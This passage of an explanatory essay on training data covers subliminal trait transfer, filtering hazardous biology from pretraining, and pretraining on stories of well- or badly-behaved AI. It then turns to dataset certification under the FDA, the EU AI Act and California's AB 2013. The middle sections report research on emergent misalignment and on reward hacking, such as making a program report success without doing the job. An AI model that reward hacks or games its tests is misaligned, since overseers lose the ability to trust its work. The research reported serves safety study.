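Checking the examples one at a time misses this because the signal is in how often things occur. Suppose the teacher's preference raises the frequency of the digit 7 from 10 to 11 per cent. A list containing a 7 would still look normal. Over 100,000 digits, the difference is about ten times the expected random variation, so a statistical test could detect it, but only if somebody had clean output from the same model for comparison. The test still wouldn't show that the difference was related to cats.

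Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. A liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64, but a liking for dolphins never transferred. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1.

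The result also depended on the standing instruction at the top of the conversation. One Qwen student named wolves 50.4 per cent of the time when tested with the instruction used in training, and 12.9 per cent of the time with no instruction. The rate before training was 8.9 per cent.

These results don't contradict the proof, which doesn't establish how far the student moves. They suggest that accidental transfer is less of a danger than the first reports implied, at least for small open models. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results by fine-tuning GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies.

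### Removing hazardous knowledge

Filtering is more promising when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They were concerned with open models, because anyone can download and retrain them and easily undo a refusal taught late in training.

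The researchers flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. About 8 per cent of the documents were flagged. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all of these. In a milder version, used for the last stage of training, they ran a classifier on the flagged documents and restored those it labelled safe. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

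On questions about hazardous biology, filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they saw all the options together, which lets a model use clues in the wording. Scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly changed. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by later safety training.

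Filtered models still did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped prevent this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Adding documents with false information about biological threats did not improve on filtering.

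The removed text included a lot of ordinary science, and standard tests may not reveal everything the models lost. A developer who changes the filter also has to pretrain the model again.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. A technical fact may appear in only a few documents, so removing them leaves the model little to learn it from. But a model can be rude without special knowledge or much exposure to abuse. O'Brien and colleagues cite work in which models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models whose training data included toxic text. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits well with Korbak and colleagues' success in keeping toxic text and marking it.

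### What models read about AI

Pretraining text includes much writing about AI, from novels about murderous computers to research on how models might deceive their developers. A model trained to act as an AI assistant might take its idea of how assistants behave from this writing. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and behaved badly (for one version) or well (for the other). These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

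They then asked two sets of questions. Each question described a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offered a good and a bad course of action. They had written the invented documents around the situations in the first set. The second set came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
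| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model choosing at random would be wrong half the time, so the first and third models were close to guessing. The extra stories about bad AI had little effect. The stories about good AI had a large effect, which carried over to the second set. But one language model wrote both sets in the same style, and many of the invented documents explain why an AI rejected the bad option. The fourth model may therefore have learned to recognise the approved answer more than to behave well.

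Some of the difference survived later training. All four models went through the same training as chat assistants. When then instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34 per cent of the time and the one trained on good examples 9 per cent. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later.

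The good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. On one school science test, the score fell from 85 to 74 per cent when the documents were included throughout training. The good examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

### From small experiments to deployed systems

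Emergent misalignment appeared in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both commercial products, so it is not limited to small models. But the training was unusual, since no developer would knowingly fine-tune a chat assistant on insecure code alone. In practice, a few bad examples would be scattered among many good ones.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When they asked it to format its answers as program code, the rate rose to 25.0 per cent, and it was still 22.3 per cent when only 20 per cent of the mixture was insecure code. Experiments on undiluted bad data therefore probably exaggerate how badly a deployed model would behave in ordinary conversation, but a developer who tests only ordinary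 conversation could miss the misalignment.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied training closer to commercial practice. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to reward hack, that is, earn a high score by exploiting a fault in the test, for instance by making a program report success without doing the job. Misalignment rose as models learned to do this, but not in models that never learned it. An instruction presenting the hack as acceptable kept misalignment near the level of models that had never hacked. Training the model beforehand on documents that taught it to regard hacking as acceptable did not have this benefit, although the model expressed the belief when asked.

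According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation in its production training and found that it substantially reduced misalignment. In such training, unlike in most of the experiments, the model learns from its own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own wrong trivia answers, it showed misalignment 11.6 per cent of the time when given the training instruction, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written the answers. The lower rate still leaves a sizeable risk whenever a later prompt resembles the training instruction.

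The pretraining results are harder to extend to larger models and deployed assistants. Marking has at least been tried at a much larger scale. Google used quality markers on a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining text, and Korbak and colleagues report that this worked well for toxicity. Several leading developers mention filtering hazardous text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result. A larger model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from related science that the filter left in. Many deployed assistants can search the web, which puts them in the situation where the filtered models did worst.

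Tice and colleagues' models were too small for tasks that require using tools and acting over many steps, so their test measured what a model picks from a short list. But a developer could test the idea on a large model with fairly little computation, because most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of the base model's training. After chat training, that version chose badly 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the version that had read such examples throughout.

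## Certifying datasets by documentation, standards and law

Researchers can run experiments like these because they control the training data. Hospitals that buy software, regulators and people whose work is in a dataset usually can't look at the data. They depend on an assurance about the dataset as a whole, which may come from a panel of experts, a form the makers filled in, a technical standard or a law.

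### Three eye specialists and a vote

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye as showing no disease or mild, moderate, severe or proliferative disease, but they often disagree. Earlier studies found kappas between 0.40 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of settling these disagreements. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs independently, and the researchers recorded the majority grade. The specialists then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed on a grade.

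The discussion changed 113 grades, about 6 per cent, and made 97 of them more severe. That percentage understates the effect on diseased eyes, because most of the photographs showed healthy ones. After the discussion, the specialists agreed that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. For 25 of these, the majority grade had been below moderate, and for 22 of the 25 it had been no disease.

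Suppose the discussion was right every time, and someone tests a perfect program against the majority grades. The program flags all 210 cases, but 25 of them count as false alarms. The majority had also flagged ten photographs that didn't show moderate disease. These count as missed cases, so the program appears to miss 5 per cent of the disease.

Krause and colleagues tested real programs against both standards. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a program scores a randomly chosen photograph with moderate or worse disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it.

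| Ground truth | Google's 2016 program | Same program, larger images | New program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The three programs rank the same under both standards, but the choice of standard could have affected which image size a team used to detect mild disease. A microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel and an early sign of the disease, may fill one pixel or less of a small image but almost seven of a larger one. Larger images raised the AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the specialists' agreed grades. They hardly helped when measured against the majority vote, probably because the vote had classed 58 of the 125 mild cases as healthy. A team that relied on the vote might reasonably have kept the small images to save computing power.

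Discussion helps with errors that several graders share, such as repeatedly mistaking dust on a lens for a microaneurysm. But even a grade that all the graders agree on is limited to what the photograph shows. Doctors generally need a scan or a stereoscopic image to see swelling at the centre of the retina, so the researchers used fatty deposits as a proxy. Some specialists had been counting deposits twice as far from the centre as others did, and they chose a single definition after discussing it.

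Discussion is also expensive. Krause and colleagues used it to label the 3,737 images with which they chose the new program's settings, and trained the program on cheaper labels. The smaller set was equal in size to 0.22 per cent of the training images. They credit it with much of the improvement, but they also changed the network and enlarged the training set, so the table doesn't show how much the smaller set contributed.

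### What the FDA asks medical developers

Medical regulators use the term "reference standard" for the answers against which developers test a program. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers of medical devices that use AI to explain how they established the reference standard and, if clinicians supplied it, who those clinicians were and how the developers combined their readings. Its reviewers could then see whether the clinicians had settled the answers behind an accuracy figure by vote or by discussion. In early 2026 the guidance was still on the FDA's list to finalise.

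The FDA reviews only software that counts as a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the 21st Century Cures Act excludes software for administrative support of a health care facility from that category. The seller of a care-management score could perhaps argue that choosing patients for a programme is administrative. If that argument succeeded, no FDA reviewer would ask why the label was cost.

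### Fifty questions about a dataset

Every component in the electronics industry comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for training data. Their form has more than fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), and covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of them:

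- Who created the dataset, on whose behalf, and who paid?
- Does it contain all possible examples, or a sample of a larger set?
- Does it identify groups of people, for example by gender or race?
- Did information about people come from them directly or from someone else?

Answering these questions honestly can expose an assumption. Someone documenting a bail dataset would have to answer the second question by saying that it covers only defendants whom a judge released. A reader could then ask about the people who stayed in jail. For ImageNet, the answer to the last question would have been that its photographs of people came from search engines.

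Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, are a shorter form of documentation for language datasets. They record which variety of a language the texts are in, who the speakers were and who the annotators were. Jigsaw never recorded this information about the annotators for its toxicity labels. A data statement would have let researchers check whether any of them spoke African American English.

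The makers of a dataset fill in these forms themselves, and usually nobody checks the answers. A datasheet lists only the problems they know about and are willing to report. ImageNet's team could truthfully have written in 2009 that 99.7 per cent of the pictures it checked were correctly labelled.

Many developers don't fill in such forms at all. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Only 44.2 per cent of the models there had a model card, a similar form for trained models, and the cards varied widely in what they covered. This figure is only a rough guide to datasets, since it covers models. Thorough documentation also takes a lot of work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes full datasheets for three popular datasets and much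 shorter "data briefs" for the rest, because the project didn't have the resources to complete the full form for every dataset.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns many of the same questions into legal duties. Article 10 covers the data used to train and test "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medicine. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text after this summer's changes. The second paragraph of Article 10 lists what a developer's data practices must deal with. The examples in the table show the kind of issue each clause raises, although the Act doesn't class all of those systems as high-risk.

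| Clause | What the developer must deal with | An example of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Design choices | Predicting watch time instead of clicks |
| (b) | How the data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, why they were first collected | Insurance claims, which exist so that insurers can pay bills |
| (c) | Preparation, including annotation, labelling, cleaning and aggregation | Taking a majority vote or keeping every answer |
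| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure and represent | That arrests show where crime happens |
| (e) | Whether the data are available, sufficient and suitable | Too few harmless comments that contain the word "gay" |
| (f) | Possible biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination | Patrols that follow past arrests and produce new ones |
| (g) | Measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases | Adding the missing harmless comments |
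| (h) | Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to fill them | Unknown outcomes for defendants in jail |

Clause (f) gives special weight to cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, evidently to address feedback loops.

The third paragraph requires the data themselves to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors, all judged against the system's intended purpose. The words "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible" leave a good deal of room for imperfect data, though critics sometimes read the paragraph as an impossible demand for perfection. It gives no maximum error rate or minimum kappa, and it doesn't explain what counts as an error when competent people disagree. For example, the eye specialists' majority grades could have passed as error-free until the same specialists discussed them.

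Under the fourth paragraph, developers must take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. A company that trained an eye-disease program on patients in California and India would have to consider whether the cameras and patients in a Portuguese clinic differ in relevant ways from those in the training data.

Developers often can't test for racial bias without knowing people's race, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. A new Article 4a replaces an exception in Article 10. It lets developers use sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, provided that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. They must protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The old exception covered only developers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers organisations that use such systems,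 and developers and users of other AI, but it doesn't require these additional groups to look for bias.

Under the EU AI Act, developers assess their own compliance for many high-risk uses, including hiring. Medical devices that already need an outside assessor generally need one for the AI rules too. The Act also requires technical documentation that the authorities can inspect, with a simplified form for smaller companies. If regulators never request this documentation, they may not discover that a self-assessment was careless.

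### New dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties applies yet. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they moved the high-risk deadlines. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

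Engineers also need something more precise than "sufficiently representative". The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the Act, including one on the quality and governance of datasets. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such standards can give a "presumption of conformity", which means that a developer who follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement unless somebody shows otherwise. The people who write the standard therefore decide much of what Article 10 requires in practice.

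The standards are behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed. By July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), the bodies had published a standard on quality management (EN 18286) but were still developing those on datasets (prEN 18284) and bias (prEN 18283).

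In the meantime, developers can use ISO/IEC 5259, a published series of international standards on data quality for machine learning. It includes ways to measure and manage properties such as completeness, balance and representativeness. A company can assess itself against the series or hire an auditor. Following the series doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act. A dataset can also score well on these measures when its label measures the wrong thing, since completeness depends on whether values are missing, not whether anyone should be predicting them.

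### Would Article 10 have caught the cost label?

A score like the care-management score that used health costs as its label could have to comply with Article 10 if, for instance, a public health service in Europe used it to decide who was eligible for care.

The data would easily satisfy much of the article. They came from tens of thousands of patients, and their origin was clear. Insurers had recorded a cost for every patient, so the label was complete, and billing errors were probably rare.

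Clause (d) is the most promising, because it requires developers to formulate their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". It works only if developers write down what they are using the label as a proxy for. If an engineer writes that a patient's medical spending in the following year represents need for care, a colleague might ask whether that holds equally for all patients. Writing only that the label represents spending would be accurate, but would probably end the discussion.

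The wording on intended purpose has a similar weakness. The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the developer specifies in its instructions, sales materials and documentation. Cost is clearly relevant if the developer sells the product as a predictor of cost, but much less clearly so if it sells the product as a way to find the patients who most need help. A regulator could look at how hospitals use the score, but the developer's description comes first.

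Clause (f) would require the developer to look for bias. Analysts might conclude that the software was fair if they compared the later costs of Black and white patients with the same score, but they would find the gap if they compared how ill those patients were. The clause doesn't prescribe either comparison, though its mention of biases that affect people's health strongly suggests comparing illness. Article 4a would at least remove one excuse for not checking, because it would let the analysts use patients' race even though the software doesn't.

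An assessor applying Article 10 would therefore probably have caught the problem with the cost label if they had insisted on a second measure of need, but a developer assessing itself against the target it had already chosen might well have missed it.

### Public summaries for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the AI Act sets a separate rule for general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants. Developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The summary is mainly meant to help authors, website owners and others enforce their rights, whereas Article 10 deals much more with whether the data suit a task.

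As Blankvoort and colleagues explain, developers fill in a six-page template from the Commission's AI Office. In the first section, they give information about themselves, the model and the types of data. In the second, they list their sources, including public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, users' data and synthetic data. In the third, they describe how they respected requests not to use material and how they removed illegal content. A company can complete the template without explaining what its quality filter discarded or who rated its chatbot's answers.

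The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Slaughter and May's *Just in time* adds that the summary must appear by the time a model enters the EU market and that the template requires less detail about licensed data.

Few companies published their summaries quickly. An exhaustive search by Blankvoort and colleagues found only five published by 12 January 2026. By early August there were 39, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab has since counted 80 and believes that 46 other models should have one. It grades each summary for transparency (how clear and complete it is) and for usefulness to people who want to act on it. The table shows some of the grades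 from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
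| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The August review explains the low grades. Most developers named Common Crawl as a source but didn't say which of its snapshots they had used, so website owners couldn't check whether their pages were in the data. None listed the websites they had crawled themselves, although the template asks for this. Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawler, so websites couldn't identify and block it. Developers also often used noncommittal wording. For example, Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, without saying whether it did.

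These grades come from one research group's reading of the rules and measure only the document, so a company that invented a clear and complete list of sources could get an A. The count of missing summaries is also provisional. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab acknowledges that a single summary might legally cover both if Sol is a version of Luna.

The AI Office is responsible for enforcement and can seek fines. According to the lab's website, which cites the news service Euractiv, the office is investigating compliance.

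### California's law and the argument about secrecy

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. Nobody approves the summary before it is published. Goodwin's *xAI Challenges California's Training Data* (2026) reports that the law covers systems released since January 2022 and lists twelve kinds of information, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them and, for labelled data, the types of label. A hospital-software company with a generative product might therefore have to disclose that its labels record costs, but it would not have to justify that choice.

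The advocacy group CAIDP says in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that several leading companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are working to comply with the law. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued instead.

xAI's case rests partly on the cost of finding good data. As Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports, the company argued that developers spend a lot of time and money on this, and that the law forces them to give the results away without compensation. It also called the law unconstitutionally vague. CAIDP replies that much of the material xAI wants to protect came from other people in the first place.

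That reply has some moral force, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the choice of pages can be valuable even when every page is public. Developers compare quality filters to find this sort of advantage, and a competitor with the full recipe could skip the experiments. A better reply is that the law requires only a high-level summary. A company can reveal that it trained on news articles, Reddit posts and licensed books without revealing its classifier threshold or the proportions of each source.

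In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge wrote that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* notes that the judge found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, and didn't decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and CAIDP expected a decision later this year.

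The Commission tried to accommodate secrecy by having developers report broad ranges of dataset size in its template instead of exact figures. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises these ranges as too vague to hold developers to account. Article 10 avoids most of the conflict because its documentation goes to authorities and assessors, not to the public, so they can read about a label or a filter that a company would never publish. The drawback is that outsiders, who found the fault in the care-management score, can't check the work of those authorities and assessors.

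Cost is a more serious objection to Article 10 than to public summaries. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative wrote the best summaries despite having far less money than Google or Microsoft, so expense can't be the main reason for the poor ones. Both developers build openly and probably have fewer secrets to protect. Testing a label properly, however, can require a second measure, expert graders and long discussions. A partial solution, from the eye-disease study, is to concentrate the experts' time on the small set of examples used to choose between designs.

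### A certificate for consent

Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in 2024, offers companies a private certificate with a much narrower scope. It certifies generative models whose developers had the right to use all the copyrighted work in their training data. The developer must own the material, have a licence for it, or use works in the public domain or under a suitable open licence. A company that relies on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without consent, doesn't qualify.

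The organisation reviews a written submission from the company about its data and its procedures for checking rights. Certification therefore gives buyers some assurance that the company had the rights to its data. Neither AB 2013 nor the European summary does this, since a developer can comply with either by disclosing that it used copyrighted books without a licence. The company also doesn't have to publish its sources, so wanting to keep them secret is less of an obstacle to certification. But the certificate depends heavily on what the company reports, and the organisation might not notice a missing licence if the company overlooked it.

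Fairly Trained doesn't assess labels, bias or accuracy. A company could license every photograph in its collection and still mislabel some of them. A photographer's permission to use a portrait also doesn't mean that the person in it has agreed, and that person might object to the category the company assigns to the picture.
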